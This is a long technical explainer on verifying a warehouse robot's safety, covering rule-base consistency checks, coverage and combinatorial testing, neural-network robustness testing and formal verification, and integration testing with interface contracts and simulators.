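A rule is redundant if the other rules already imply it. Suppose someone adds "stop if a person is nearer than 1 metre". The engineers ask the solver whether the robot can violate this rule while obeying all the others. The solver returns "unsatisfiable", so the new rule changes nothing. It would matter if someone later lowered the 1.6-metre threshold to 0.8, perhaps forgetting the 1-metre rule. Redundancy can also be a sign of an unfinished edit. Preece and Shinghal describe DISPLAN, a health-care planning system in which one rule stated that lucid patients have no problem with their mental state, and two others together implied the same thing. The developers had introduced a new concept without fully updating the knowledge base.

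Rules are circular if a conclusion depends on itself. In DISPLAN, a patient needed extra support with mobility if the family could not help and no service already provided support. A service provided support if the patient needed extra support. The reasoning engine could not answer either question without first answering the other.

A rule is unreachable if no possible situation triggers it. A fault-diagnosis system built for NASA contained a rule that required one control function to be off while the gyro was on, which was impossible. The rule should have required the function to be on. Finding such mistakes across long chains of rules can take a lot of computation, because the number of chains can grow exponentially with their length. Preece and Shinghal could still search five real systems exhaustively, because most of the chains were short.

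When the order of events matters, engineers can use a model checker, a program that explores every state a model of the system can reach. *Verification of confliction and unreachability in rule-based expert systems with model checking* (2014) uses the model checker UPPAAL to find conflicting and unreachable rules. *A Fuzzy Approach to the Specification, Verification and Validation* (2025) converts the rules into a Petri net, a graph of conditions and transitions, and searches its reachable states for gaps, conflicts, circularity and redundancy.

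### Priority between rules

A solver can find the clash between the stopping rule and the exit rule, but people have to decide which rule takes priority. They often express priority with the word "unless". *Fuzzy Representation of Norms* (2026) gives the example of a care robot that opens the curtains on request, unless the user is undressed, unless the user is also highly distressed. The second exception overrides the first, so the robot should open the curtains for a user who is both undressed and highly distressed. If a programmer nests the exceptions in the wrong order, the robot will keep the curtains closed for that user.

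The robot's maker and a fire-safety officer might agree that stopping takes priority over clearing the exit. The exit rule then applies unless a person is nearer than 1.6 metres or the network returns no distance, and the solver no longer finds a conflict. The engineers then use a model checker to test whether a robot that blocks an exit always clears it eventually. It returns a counterexample in which a person stands 1 metre in front of the robot and each waits for the other to move. The rules need another action, such as backing away if a rear sensor shows that the path is free.

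### Correct logic with wrong knowledge

A rule set can pass all these checks and still be wrong. Preece's *Evaluating Verification and Validation Methods in Knowledge Engineering* uses the traditional distinction between verification (building the system right) and validation (building the right system).

Knowledge can be out of date. If builders move an emergency exit and nobody updates the robot's map, the robot will creep away from a blank wall and may park in front of the new exit. The solver can't detect this because the old map is consistent. Comparing the knowledge with another source can help. In *Detecting Knowledge Inconsistencies Across Text, Tables, and Knowledge Graphs*, Wei, Ehrhart and Troncy (2026) compared tables with Wikidata, a public knowledge base that volunteers maintain. They found direct conflicts, missing information and facts that referred to different times, although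 errors in their automatically generated queries limited the comparison.

Engineers can also choose a bad threshold. If worn brakes slow the robot at 0.9 metres per second squared instead of 1.5, its stopping distance grows from 1.2 to 1.7 metres. The robot can then hit someone even though the rule fired correctly. If the engineers add the braking equation to the model, the solver can compare the threshold with the stopping distance for every permitted load, but someone still has to measure the braking.

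A rule's symbols may not match what the sensors deliver. The fire-safety officer may have meant the exit rule to apply only during an evacuation. If the robot receives no signal from the fire alarm, the programmer has no symbol for "evacuation" and may leave the condition out. *NeuroSTAR* (2026), which presents a system for translating written requirements into logic, found that missing vocabulary was the main limitation in formalising driving law. Even an available symbol can mislead. For example, "person" in the stopping rule covers only the people the network detects.

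Experts therefore need to check what the rules do as well as read them. According to Preece, developers most often rely on proofreading, which is arguably the least reliable method. Engineers can instead describe specific situations, such as a person 1.2 metres away at an exit, and ask experts what the robot should do before showing them what it does. Precise summaries also help. Vatsa, Hall and Eiers (2025), in *Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis*, gave reviewers formally derived summaries of rules about access to cloud systems. On the hardest task, the reviewers' accuracy in judging changes to the rules rose from 39% to 93%.

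### Errors in the reasoning engine

Correct rules can produce a wrong answer if the engine misapplies them. Preece and Shinghal recommend verifying the rules and the engine separately, but anyone checking the rules has to state what they assume about the engine. A fault-diagnosis system at Bell Canada had two nearly identical rules that gave different repair advice. One required an extra warning lamp to be lit, so both rules applied when that lamp was lit. The system worked because the more specific rule came first and the engine always chose the first match. If someone had reordered the rules, or moved them to an engine that chose differently, technicians could have received the wrong advice.

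In *On the Use of Available Testing Methods for Verification & Validation*, Wotawa (2021) suggests testing the program that reads the rules, then the engine, then both together. Testers can feed random inputs to the rule-reading program. For the engine, they can shuffle the rules and check that the conclusions stay the same, without needing to know the correct ones. This test suits only engines designed so that rule order has no effect. Bell Canada's engine was not designed that way, so it would fail.

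Solvers can also contain errors. *Once4All* (2025) describes how to test them with formulas from generators written by a language model. For an important proof, engineers can run the same query on two independently developed solvers.

### Structural coverage and combinatorial tests

Testing runs the actual code, so it can catch programming mistakes that a proof about a model of the rules can miss, such as a mistyped number or a missing condition. Structural coverage measures how much of the code or rule base the tests have exercised. For the most critical software, aviation standards call for a demanding form of it, modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC). The tests must make each condition in a decision both true and false, produce both outcomes of the decision, and show that each condition can change the outcome while the others stay the same.

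The repaired exit rule makes the robot move slowly only if three conditions hold. Four tests achieve MC/DC:

| Test | Robot blocks exit | No reported distance below 1.6 m | Network returned a distance | Move slowly? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| 2 | no | yes | yes | no |
| 3 | yes | no | yes | no |
| 4 | yes | yes | no | no |

Tests 2 to 4 each differ from test 1 in one condition, and the outcome changes. A decision with n conditions needs at least n + 1 such tests, while testing every combination takes 2ⁿ. If the programmer forgot to check whether the network had returned a distance, the code would pass the first three tests and fail the fourth.

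MC/DC can't reveal that a rule is missing. The original stopping rule has only one condition, so tests at 1.2 and 2 metres cover it fully without checking what happens when no distance is supplied. The code would also pass both tests if the programmer had typed 1.9 instead of 1.6. Tests on either side of the threshold, at 1.59 and 1.60 metres, would expose that mistake.

Testers use combinatorial testing to look for faults that appear only when certain values occur together. Suppose they vary the distance reading (near, far or missing), the location (aisle, exit or packing table), the load (empty, half or full) and the battery (low, medium or full). These values form 81 combinations, but nine well-chosen tests include every pair. One of the nine places a person near a robot at an exit and reveals the original conflict. These tests could miss a fault that requires three particular values,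 and covering every triple takes 27 tests.

Wotawa reports a simulated study of automated emergency braking that used this method. Of 319 tests, 9 led to crashes and 30 were critical. In one crash, the car braked behind another vehicle, a pedestrian crossed safely from the left, and the car hit a second pedestrian coming from the right. Because the testers chose the combinations for coverage, the 9 crashes do not give a failure rate for ordinary driving.

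### What studies of expert systems found

Most of the evidence on how well these checks work comes from expert systems, which apply an expert's knowledge as rules. Preece and Shinghal checked five such systems after their developers had finished testing and delivered them, and still found anomalies, many of which revealed real errors. The checks that took the least effort to run, for conditions that nothing could satisfy and for conclusions or inputs that no rule used, were among the most useful. Other warnings were often false alarms. For example, the checking tool reported a missing rule for the case where a technician had replaced a fuse that had not blown, but the system would never have reached that question.

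Preece also describes a controlled experiment with two systems from the nuclear power industry. Groups with a checking tool found almost twice as many planted faults as groups without one, in 18% less time.

Different tools find different faults. In *Evaluation of Verification Tools for Knowledge-Based Systems*, Preece, Talbot and Vignollet planted about 25 faults in each of three copies of a 207-rule system for managing satellite batteries. A consistency checker found at least 35% of the faults in each copy, a completeness checker at least 27% and a test generator at least 31%. Together they found more than 61%. The completeness checker was good at detecting deleted rules, but all three tools did poorly with wrong numbers, partly because the generated tests did not use values at the thresholds. Analysing the results for each copy took about two hours for consistency, half a day for completeness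 and two days for testing.

These results support combining the methods, but they also mean that all three together could miss more than a third of the planted faults. Preece considered the overall evidence sparse because there were few studies and they used different tools and systems.

### Large knowledge bases and rules written by language models

Wikidata is too large to check by hand. Its editors declare constraints, such as which kinds of thing can have a "notable work". *WiCleanData* (Peng, Jeanmougin and Bonald, 2026) reports about 6 million violations of these type constraints, but many of the facts involved are valid. For example, a valid fact about Max, an animal actor in the film *The Mask*, counts as a violation because the constraint does not allow for individual animals. *Disjointness Violations in Wikidata* (2024) counted about 10 million cases in which a class or item belonged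 to two categories that should not overlap. Free text has similar problems. *Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models* (2025) estimates that about 3.3% of the facts in Wikipedia contradict other facts in it.

Peng and colleagues had three language models vote on the links between Wikidata's categories, then simplified the constraints and removed the facts that still violated them. The result has no type violations, no loops and none of the original's 511,000 redundant links. But the method also dropped 7% of the original facts, some because they lacked type information, so part of the consistency may have come from deleting true statements. The models also judged each link separately, so errors can build up along a chain. For example, the cleaned version correctly classifies a book as a communications medium, but further links make it a kind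 of state.

Developers also use language models to turn written policies into rules. In *NOMOS*, Yu, Kim and Choi (2026) found structural defects in 37% of the candidate rules extracted from an airline's customer-service policy and 13% of those from a retailer's. In one case, "authenticate the user before any action" became a rule that blocked every tool until the user had authenticated, including the two tools needed for authentication. The system in *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (2026) checks for invalid, vacuous and conflicting rules, then returns the errors to the model for up to three more attempts.

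These checks don't establish that a rule means the same as the original text. In *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett (2026) used language models to translate Texas traffic and wildlife laws into logic, back into English and then into logic again. An SMT solver found the two logical versions equivalent for 45% to 67% of the rules, depending on the model and the law, and for 79% to 95% after targeted repairs. However, a separate language model judged that the meaning of about 16% of the rules that passed had changed. That judgement is unreliable, but the solver's comparison can miss errors. If the first translation drops a condition, the later ones can omit it too, and the two logical versions will still match.

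The rules that still failed after attempted repairs involved missing vocabulary, nested conditions, exceptions, or thresholds that depended on another variable. The robot's exit rule has an exception, and its stopping threshold should depend on the load. The experiments used Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, and newer models may make fewer mistakes. Amrollahi and colleagues advise against using the rules in safety-critical systems, even those that pass, unless an independent expert in formal methods has reviewed them.

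## Testing the robustness of the learned component

Even a correct stopping rule fails if blur or low sun pushes the network's distance estimate too high. Robustness tests measure how much the estimate changes when the image does. For some networks, a program can also prove that the change stays within a limit.

### What local robustness means

Let f(x) be the network's distance estimate for the image x. The network is locally robust at x if

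|f(x′) − f(x)| ≤ δ for every image x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε

Here ε limits the change to the image and δ limits the change in the estimate. Engineers often measure the change to the image by the largest change in any pixel. If brightness ranges from 0 to 255 and ε = 2, every pixel may become up to two levels lighter or darker, in any pattern. A classifier outputs a label instead of a number, so the label has to stay the same.

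The warehouse robot's network must not overestimate a distance by more than 0.3 metres. If it already overestimates by 0.1 metres on the undisturbed image, a disturbance must not add more than 0.2 metres, so the engineers set δ to 0.2. They can allow larger underestimates, which only make the robot stop early.

The definition compares the network's output with its own earlier output, not with the true value. A network that returned 5 metres for every image would be perfectly robust by this definition, but the robot would never stop. The definition is also local, so results for 1,000 test images cover only a small neighbourhood around each one, and the next image from the camera will almost certainly lie outside all of them.

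*Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (ISO/IEC 24029-2, 2023) uses "stability" for how much an output stays the same when the inputs change, and "sensitivity" for how much it varies.

### Corruption, worst cases and shifts in the data

Natural corruption is unintended damage to an image, such as blur from vibration or a column of pixels lost by the sensor. Engineers test how well the learned component handles it with a corruption suite, a program that applies such faults to test images at increasing severity.

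A worst-case perturbation is the most harmful change to the input within a given limit. Random noise of two brightness levels may hardly affect the distance estimate, while a carefully chosen pattern of the same size moves it by metres. Engineers use a search algorithm to look for such patterns, or formal verification to prove that none exists.

The data can also shift, so that clear, undamaged images come from a different population than the test images. For example, workers may get new uniforms, or the warehouse may move to another building. Testers need new recordings for such conditions.

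A draft of Part 3, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2025), distinguishes robustness inside the intended domain from robustness outside it. For a system that recognises the German spoken in Germany, background noise is inside the domain and Austrian German is outside it. A change in how often conditions occur also counts as a shift, for example if the robot starts working at night and more of its encounters happen in dark aisles.

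Testing outside the domain does not extend the domain. If the robot's maker tests how the network responds to a child-sized dummy, the maker can tell buyers what may happen if a child gets in, but still can't claim that the robot is safe around children.

### Corruption suites, worst-case search and metamorphic tests

In *On Assessing ML Model Robustness*, Awadid and Robert describe the test procedure of Confiance.ai, a French research programme. The requirement must state how far the model's behaviour may deviate at a given intensity of disturbance. For the robot, the requirement might be that blur of up to 6 pixels raises the distance estimate by at most 0.2 metres. The engineer chooses a tool that suits the data and the disturbance, applies the disturbance to the test images and compares the model's results with those for the original images. If the deviation is slightly too large, the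 engineer can reduce the intensity until the model passes.

This last step measures how much the model tolerates, but the measured limit must not replace the required one. A network that tolerates at most 4 pixels of blur fails if the requirement is 6. Awadid and Robert report that industrial partners applied the procedure to weld inspection and demand forecasting, among other tasks, but the results are confidential.

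One of the programme's tools links its image faults to physical causes. It uses Gaussian noise for electrical interference, blur for camera vibration, missing pixels or lines for sensor failure, and defocus for changes in the camera's focus. This makes a test easier to justify, because engineers can measure how much the camera vibrates.

For worst-case search, a common method is projected gradient descent. To find the change that raises the distance estimate most, the program repeats the step

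x_new = clip(x + α · sign(∇f(x)))

The gradient ∇f(x) shows whether brightening each pixel would raise or lower the estimate. The program moves every pixel a small step α in the direction that raises the estimate. If a pixel has changed by more than ε in total, "clip" returns it to the edge of the permitted range. After many steps, the program starts again from another random point.

If the search finds a failure, the engineers have a concrete image to examine, but a failure may exist even when the search finds none. The annual competition for neural-network verification tools includes 60 problems, some of which contain failures that their designers hid from this kind of search. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that a simple tool using projected gradient descent found no failures in these problems,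 while α,β-CROWN, which combines several methods, found 45.

A metamorphic test checks a relation between outputs, so testers don't need to know the correct answer for each image. If they mirror an image of the aisle, the estimated distance to the person should stay the same. If they move a dummy half a metre further away, the estimate should rise by about half a metre. A network that overestimates every distance by 0.4 metres would pass both tests, so the tests can't replace measurements of the true distance.

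Researchers have also tried to adapt structural coverage to neural networks. Neuron coverage, for instance, is the share of neurons that the tests activate. But neurons, unlike program variables, have no clear meaning, and Bensalem and colleagues point out that higher coverage correlates only weakly with defects. Activating 98% of the robot's neurons during testing would therefore be poor evidence that the network finds people.

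### Choosing realistic ranges

Engineers can derive the range of a disturbance from the operating domain. Suppose the robot turns at up to 30 degrees per second and the camera exposes each image for 10 milliseconds. The view then moves up to 0.3 degrees during the exposure. If the image has 20 pixels per degree, this smears each point across up to 6 pixels. In a dim aisle, the camera may need 30 milliseconds, which increases the blur to 18 pixels.

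The tests have to combine dim light with turning. The draft of Part 3 requires developers to test disturbances separately where possible, and in meaningful combinations. Testing every combination would take too long, but the robot's engineers can justify testing this one because the two conditions share a physical cause.

The draft calls this derivation from the domain a top-down process. In the bottom-up process, developers start with failures recorded in use and look for disturbances they had not considered, such as reflections from plastic wrap. The top-down process suits the start of a project, when there are no field data yet, and the bottom-up process can later add the disturbances it missed.

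### What the ISO/IEC 24029 standards contribute

The series gives developers and assessors a common procedure. Part 1, ISO/IEC's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2021), is a technical report that surveys existing methods. Part 2 covers formal methods, in which engineers describe the network as a mathematical function, state a requirement and apply a method that yields a proof, a counterexample or an inconclusive result. Part 3 covers statistical methods, which can test a wider range of conditions but prove nothing about untested ones. Voting on the Part 3 draft closed on 28 April 2026, according to ISO/IEC's project listing.

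The draft requires developers to document the disturbances they considered, set their own thresholds and justify both. Developers who set no threshold at the outset must define one later, taking the system's baseline performance into account. The risk is that they will choose a threshold the network already meets. The robot's engineers avoid this by deriving their 0.3-metre limit from the braking distance.

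Under the draft, engineers should also check that a network still meets its thresholds after they move it to hardware that calculates with fewer digits. Once the system is in use, they have to collect representative data regularly and repeat the assessment, more often where the risk is higher.

### Proving a limit with bounds and branches

A verification program works with ranges instead of single values. Consider a tiny network with one input x between 0.4 and 0.6, two neurons and one output:

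h1 = max(0, 2x − 0.5)

h2 = max(0, 1 − x)

y = h1 + h2

Suppose the engineers need to prove that y is at least 0.8. The simplest form of bound propagation, interval arithmetic, calculates the lowest and highest value at each step. It gives a range of 0.3 to 0.7 for h1 and 0.4 to 0.6 for h2. Adding the limits gives a range of 0.7 to 1.3 for y, which includes values below 0.8, so the result is inconclusive.

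The property is true. Both neurons are positive over the whole input range, so y = (2x − 0.5) + (1 − x) = x + 0.5, which lies between 0.9 and 1.1. Interval arithmetic bounds each neuron separately, so it adds the lowest h1, which occurs at x = 0.4, to the lowest h2, which occurs at x = 0.6, although x can't have both values at once.

Branching can repair this. The program splits the input range at 0.5 and calculates the intervals for each half:

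| Range of x | h1 | h2 | y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 to 0.5 | 0.3 to 0.5 | 0.5 to 0.6 | 0.8 to 1.1 |
| 0.5 to 0.6 | 0.5 to 0.7 | 0.4 to 0.5 | 0.9 to 1.2 |

The output is at least 0.8 in both halves, which proves the property. If the engineers had asked for y to be at least 0.95, the program could have returned x = 0.4 as a counterexample, because y is then 0.9.

Linear bound propagation needs no split here because it keeps each neuron as an expression in x. Bounding is harder when a neuron can switch between zero and a positive value. If x ranges from 0 to 0.6, h1 is zero up to x = 0.25 and then rises. The program can bound h1 from below with a straight line a · (2x − 0.5), for any slope factor a between 0 and 1. With a = 0, it can prove only that y is at least 0.4, and with a = 1, at least 0.5. With a = 0.5, the x terms cancel and the bound becomes 0.75, which is the true minimum.

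α,β-CROWN searches for good slopes of this kind throughout a network. When the bounds are still too loose, it splits the problem into one case where a neuron is off and one where it is on, and recalculates the bounds for each. With n such neurons there can be up to 2ⁿ cases, so the tool's speed depends on eliminating most of them early.

The proof applies to a mathematical model of the network, and many verification methods assume exact arithmetic, but processors round their results. The competition organisers had to add a category for counterexamples that violated a property only within a tolerance of 0.0001. The robot's engineers should therefore leave a margin between the proved bound and the 0.2-metre limit, and check the rounding on the robot's own processor.

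### What verification tools can prove in 2026

The competition's main track had 3,373 problems, each with a network, a property and a time limit. A tool solved a problem by proving the property or finding a counterexample. α,β-CROWN came first, solving 3,164 problems (94%) with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Vibecheck, which two researchers built in two months using the coding tool Claude Code, solved 3,108. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool, solved 1,551, so nearly half the problems did not need the most advanced methods.

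The results of α,β-CROWN varied widely between types of network:

| Task | Parameters | Property | Time limit per problem | Solved | Proved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | Turn advice meets safety conditions | 116 seconds | 186 of 186 | 139 |
| Photo classification, 100 classes | 2.5 to 3.8 million | Small pixel changes leave the label unchanged | 100 seconds | 160 of 200 | 127 |
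| Photo classification with a transformer | 68,000 to 76,000 | Changes of one brightness level leave the label unchanged | 100 seconds | 123 of 200 | 123 |
| Traffic-sign recognition | 0.9 to 1.8 million | Changes of 1 to 15 levels leave the label unchanged | 480 seconds | 36 of 45 | 0 |
| Large photo classifier (VGG-16) | 138 million | Changes to between one pixel and all pixels leave the label unchanged | 20 minutes on average | 18 of 18 | 18 |

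In 2023, Bensalem and colleagues put the limit for methods that calculate approximate bounds at about 10,000 hidden neurons. The VGG-16 result far exceeds that, though some of its properties involve only a few pixels. Size is a poor guide to difficulty. The transformers were tiny by comparison, but they contain more kinds of nonlinear operation, and the tool left 77 of the 200 problems unsolved. For the traffic signs, it found 36 counterexamples and no proofs. Counterexamples count as solved problems, so a high share of solved problems can mean that the networks were fragile.

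The shares of problems solved don't measure how robust the networks are in general. For example, the designers of the 100-class photo problems left out images that a simple method could verify, to make the competition harder.

An assessor also has to consider errors in the verification tools. In the main track, α,β-CROWN gave one result that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, while fourth-placed NeuralSAT gave 94. ACT reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems, 77 more than α,β-CROWN. This may be a real advance, but the benchmark's designers had removed most problems with known counterexamples, so false proofs could easily go unnoticed. ACT also gave 10 incorrect results on other problems. Ladner and colleagues want future competitions to require proofs that another program can check. Until then, engineers can at least compare the results of two independent verifiers, as they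 would with solvers for rules.

Making a network easier to verify can reduce its accuracy. Konstantin Kaulen supplied networks trained for provable robustness. One network classified 84% of a test set of small photographs in ten classes correctly, and α,β-CROWN could prove 66% both correct and robust to changes of two brightness levels. A similar network, tested against changes of eight levels, classified 57% correctly, and 35% could be proved both correct and robust. Its 43% error rate would be too high for a warehouse robot, even with strong proofs for the other images.

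### Randomised smoothing

In randomised smoothing, engineers add random noise to many copies of an image, run the network on each copy and take the most common answer. They don't need to analyse the inside of the network. To apply the basic method to the robot, they would turn the distance estimate into a yes-or-no answer about whether anyone is nearer than 1.6 metres.

Suppose the noise in each pixel value follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and the winning answer has a probability of at least p, where p is more than one half. The vote then stays the same for every change to the image smaller than

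R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. The formula measures the change as the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all pixel values. It works because the noisy copies of two similar images overlap so much that a clear majority for one can't become a minority for the other.

If σ is 64 brightness levels and all 1,000 noisy copies give the answer "yes", the engineers can be 99.9% confident that p is at least 0.993, which gives a radius R of about 158. An attacker could change a single pixel value by almost 158 levels without changing the vote. If the attacker spread the change evenly over all 150,528 values in a colour image, the radius would allow only about 0.4 levels per value.

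The guarantee covers every change within the radius, including the worst one. Testing random disturbances only estimates how often they cause a failure and does not rule out a rare harmful one. The guarantee is probabilistic, unlike a correct proof, because the engineers estimate p from a sample. At 99.9% confidence, on average up to 1 in 1,000 such estimates could be too high, and the corresponding guarantees could be false.

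The method suits networks that are too large or complicated for a verifier, but the guarantee applies to the vote, not to the original network. The robot would therefore have to take a vote for every camera image. If one run of the network takes 5 milliseconds, processing even 100 copies one after another takes half a second, which is longer than the 0.3 seconds the engineers allowed between image and braking. Heavy noise can also hide a distant person, so the voting system needs its own accuracy tests.

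### Do small perturbations matter in a warehouse?

Much of this research concerns changes too small to explain a real accident. One set of competition problems tests whether classifiers of indoor objects keep their answers when the camera moves. α,β-CROWN solved 99 of the 100 problems and proved that the answer stays the same in 93, but the camera moves only around a hundredth of a millimetre, which the robot travels in 7 microseconds. Similarly, low sun can change many pixels by a hundred levels rather than one or two. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) argues that verified properties of a model give practical assurance only when engineers connect them to the requirements of the whole system.

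The objection holds when the component passes the test, because engineers learn little about how it handles glare from a proof that changing pixels by one brightness level does not alter its answer. A failure is more informative. If an invisible change moves the distance estimate by a metre, the engineers have reason to distrust the estimate on ordinary images too, since camera noise alone changes pixels by a few levels.

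Verification can also cover large changes to the input. The aircraft networks have only five inputs, which describe the positions and movements of two aircraft, so a proof can cover a large range of real flight situations. Networks that process camera images have far more inputs, but engineers can often describe a real disturbance with a few numbers. They add a function that turns those numbers into input images for the network, then verify the function and the network together.

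One set of competition problems resembles the robot's task. A generator network produces camera images of a vehicle at a chosen distance, with four other numbers controlling the surroundings, and a second network estimates the distance from the image. The combined networks had between 500,000 and 68 million parameters. The tools had to determine whether the estimate stayed close to the chosen distance throughout a range of these five numbers. α,β-CROWN solved 20 of the 21 problems, proving 8 and finding counterexamples for 12. The proofs cover only images that the generator can produce, so their value depends on how well the generator represents real images.

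The robot's engineers could use a simpler function that multiplies the brightness of an image by a factor between 0.7 and 1.3. They would then try to prove that no factor in this range raises the distance estimate by more than 0.2 metres. The 0.2-metre limit connects the proof to the stopping distance, and the function leaves one number to vary instead of hundreds of thousands of pixel values. To extend the result beyond the images they verified, the engineers would still need a representative sample of encounters, as in any statistical test. They would also have to record real images at the loading door, because a brightness factor can't represent low sun, which hides parts of the scene and casts hard shadows.

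## Testing the learned and rule-based components together

The network and the rules can each pass their own tests and still fail once engineers connect them. The warehouse robot's engineers, for example, allowed 0.3 seconds between taking an image and applying the brakes. But the camera takes ten images a second, so if a person comes within range just after one image, the next may be up to 0.1 seconds away. The reaction time can therefore reach 0.4 seconds. At 1.5 metres per second, the robot travels 0.6 metres in that time and another 0.75 metres while braking, so it needs 1.35 metres to stop, rather than the 1.2 metres it would need with a 0.3-second reaction time.

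The stopping rule triggers at an estimated distance of 1.6 metres, which leaves 0.25 metres for errors. If the network overestimates the distance to a stationary person by 0.2 metres, the robot stops 5 centimetres short, but if the error is 0.3 metres, it hits the person at about 0.4 metres per second. The original error limit of 0.3 metres was correct for the shorter delay but is now unsafe, even though the network and the rule haven't changed. The robustness tests also need a stricter limit, because they allowed a disturbance to add 0.2 metres to an existing error of 0.1 metres.

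### Other failures that appear only in combination

Information about uncertainty can get lost between components. Suppose the network estimates 1.8 metres in a dark aisle, but the true distance could be from 1.3 to 2.3 metres. If the rule receives only the 1.8, the robot drives on. The National Academies conclude that learned components have to supply calibrated uncertainty, meaning that a range given with 99% probability contains the true value 99% of the time. The rule could then use the lower end of the range and stop. The robot could also slow down and move closer for a better view, as the Academies suggest for a car that cannot identify an object 100 metres ahead.

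One error can also lead to another, because each decision affects what the camera sees next. After the robot stops 5 centimetres from someone, its camera may see only a pair of trousers. If the network doesn't recognise a person, it returns 20 metres, and the driving rule starts the robot again. In a test on separate images, the same mistake would count as one error among thousands of images.

Engineers may also apply a rule outside its assumptions, for example by relying on the stopping rule when people are walking. The robot needs 1.4 seconds to stop, and someone walking towards it at 1 metre per second covers 1.4 metres in that time, so the rule would have to trigger at 2.75 metres even if the network's estimate were perfect.

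### Writing the interface contract

For a stationary person, the robot is safe if

threshold ≥ v · t + v² / (2a) + e + c

where v is the speed, t the reaction time, a the braking deceleration, e the largest overestimate and c the clearance. With the robot's values, 1.6 = 0.6 + 0.75 + 0.2 + 0.05. The engineers originally planned a clearance of 0.1 metres. To keep it, they have to reduce the permitted error to 0.15 metres or raise the threshold to 1.65. The people who train the network and the people who write the rules have to make this choice together.

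An interface contract records the result, along with everything else the rule needs to know about the estimate. Zheng and colleagues recommend that it cover units, coordinates, timing, uncertainty, the source of the information and the treatment of unknown cases. The robot's contract might look like this:

| Item | What the network supplies | What can happen otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity | Metres from the front bumper to the nearest part of the person | The network measures to the torso and the robot hits a foot |
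| Error | At most 0.2 metres too high in all but 8 of 100,000 encounters | The robot brakes too late |
| Uncertainty | A range that contains the true distance 99% of the time | The rule treats a guess as a measurement |
| Time | A time stamp, and delivery within 0.2 seconds of the image | The rule uses an outdated distance |
| Missing results | Separate codes for "nobody in view", "cannot tell" and "no image" | The rule treats a camera fault as an empty aisle |
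| Conditions | 100 to 1,000 lux, a clean lens, adults in work clothes | The rule relies on estimates that nobody has tested |

The contract also has to state what the rule must do, for example that it stops the robot if the code is "cannot tell" or the time stamp is too old. The contract makes the effects of later changes easier to see. If a manager raises the speed to 1.6 metres per second, the stopping distance grows to 1.49 metres, and an error of 0.2 metres is no longer safe.

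Engineers have to test each line of a contract, because writing down a guarantee does not make it true. Some conditions are also hard to check during operation. A robot can measure light levels with a sensor, but it would need another learned component to recognise that a visitor is a child. The National Academies warn that a detector that uses machine learning to tell when a system has left its operating domain makes errors of its own.

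### From connected components to field trials

Engineers can start integration testing with recorded images for which they have measured the true distance. They run the images through the real network, message link and rule, concentrating on distances between 1.3 and 1.7 metres, where a small error changes the decision. They also inject faults, which Wotawa recommends for finding out how a system reacts when something has gone wrong. For example, they can delay a message by 0.1 seconds, drop an image or send centimetres instead of metres. Tests with recorded images can't reveal feedback, because the robot's actions don't change the images.

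In a simulator, the robot's actions do change the next image. Engineers start with the scenarios in their catalogue and vary the details, such as when a person steps out from behind a pallet and how quickly they walk. They can then use a search algorithm to look for failures. Wotawa describes a genetic algorithm that researchers used to test automated emergency braking. The algorithm treats each scenario as a set of genes, scores how dangerous the outcome is, then combines and mutates the most dangerous scenarios to produce the next generation. For the robot, the score might be the smallest distance to the person. Random testing sometimes finds failures faster and takes almost no effort to set up, so engineers should try it too.

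Next, engineers connect the simulator to the robot's own computer and brake controller, which is called hardware in the loop. This reveals delays that don't occur on a desktop machine. If the robot's processor slows down when hot and adds a delay of 0.1 seconds, the robot travels another 15 centimetres, three times the remaining clearance.

Field trials can begin with dummies and continue with supervised work among staff at reduced speed. They may reveal behaviour missing from the catalogue, such as workers stepping in front of the robot to cross the aisle because they have learned that it always stops. Engineers can add this scenario to the simulator and repeat the search. To show that the robot misses at most 1 stop in 10,000, they still need to test the final versions of all components on a separate representative sample.

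### Test oracles and scenario coverage

A test oracle determines whether a run passed. For driving, Wotawa suggests the time to collision, which is the distance divided by the closing speed. A robot 0.6 metres from a person and approaching at 1.5 metres per second has 0.4 seconds left. Zero means a crash, and testers may also fail runs with small positive values.

Testing the robot requires a second measure, its smallest distance from a person during the run, because the time to collision becomes infinite when the robot stops, even if it is only 5 centimetres from someone. The oracle must not take this distance from the network under test. It can use the true positions in a simulator, or get them from a ceiling-mounted tracking system in a field trial. Testers also have to check that the robot delivers its goods, since a robot that never moves would pass every collision test.

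Metamorphic tests work for the whole system too. For example, if testers add a second person behind the first, the robot should not stop any later.

Scenario coverage measures how much of the catalogue the tests exercise. Zheng and colleagues propose measuring it by the objects, relations and changes of state that occur, by known hazards, and by how closely the tests approach the limits in the contracts. Suppose the robot's catalogue combines four lighting conditions, three kinds of movement and three degrees of concealment, which makes 36 types of scenario. Testing 33 of them gives 92% coverage. If the three untested types are those with low sun and a person walking towards the robot, the testers have left out some of the most dangerous cases. A report should therefore list the gaps as well as the percentage.

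Coverage also doesn't measure how often the robot fails in a scenario that the testers ran only once, and it can't include scenarios that nobody thought of. If field trials are still producing new types of scenario every week, 100% coverage of the catalogue is weak evidence.

### What a simulator must show before its results count

A failure in a simulator is useful even if the simulator is crude, because engineers can try to reproduce it with the real robot. A pass is harder to interpret, since the simulator may omit something that would make the real robot fail. Bensalem and colleagues want simulators to reach "a sufficient level of fidelity", but this phrase does not specify how much is sufficient.

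The robot's stopping calculation helps answer this. If the simulated brakes slow the robot at 1.6 metres per second squared instead of 1.5, the simulated braking distance is almost 5 centimetres too short, which is nearly the whole clearance. Engineers therefore have to compare simulated and measured stopping distances for different loads and floors, and show that the difference is small compared with the clearance. They have to do the same for delays.

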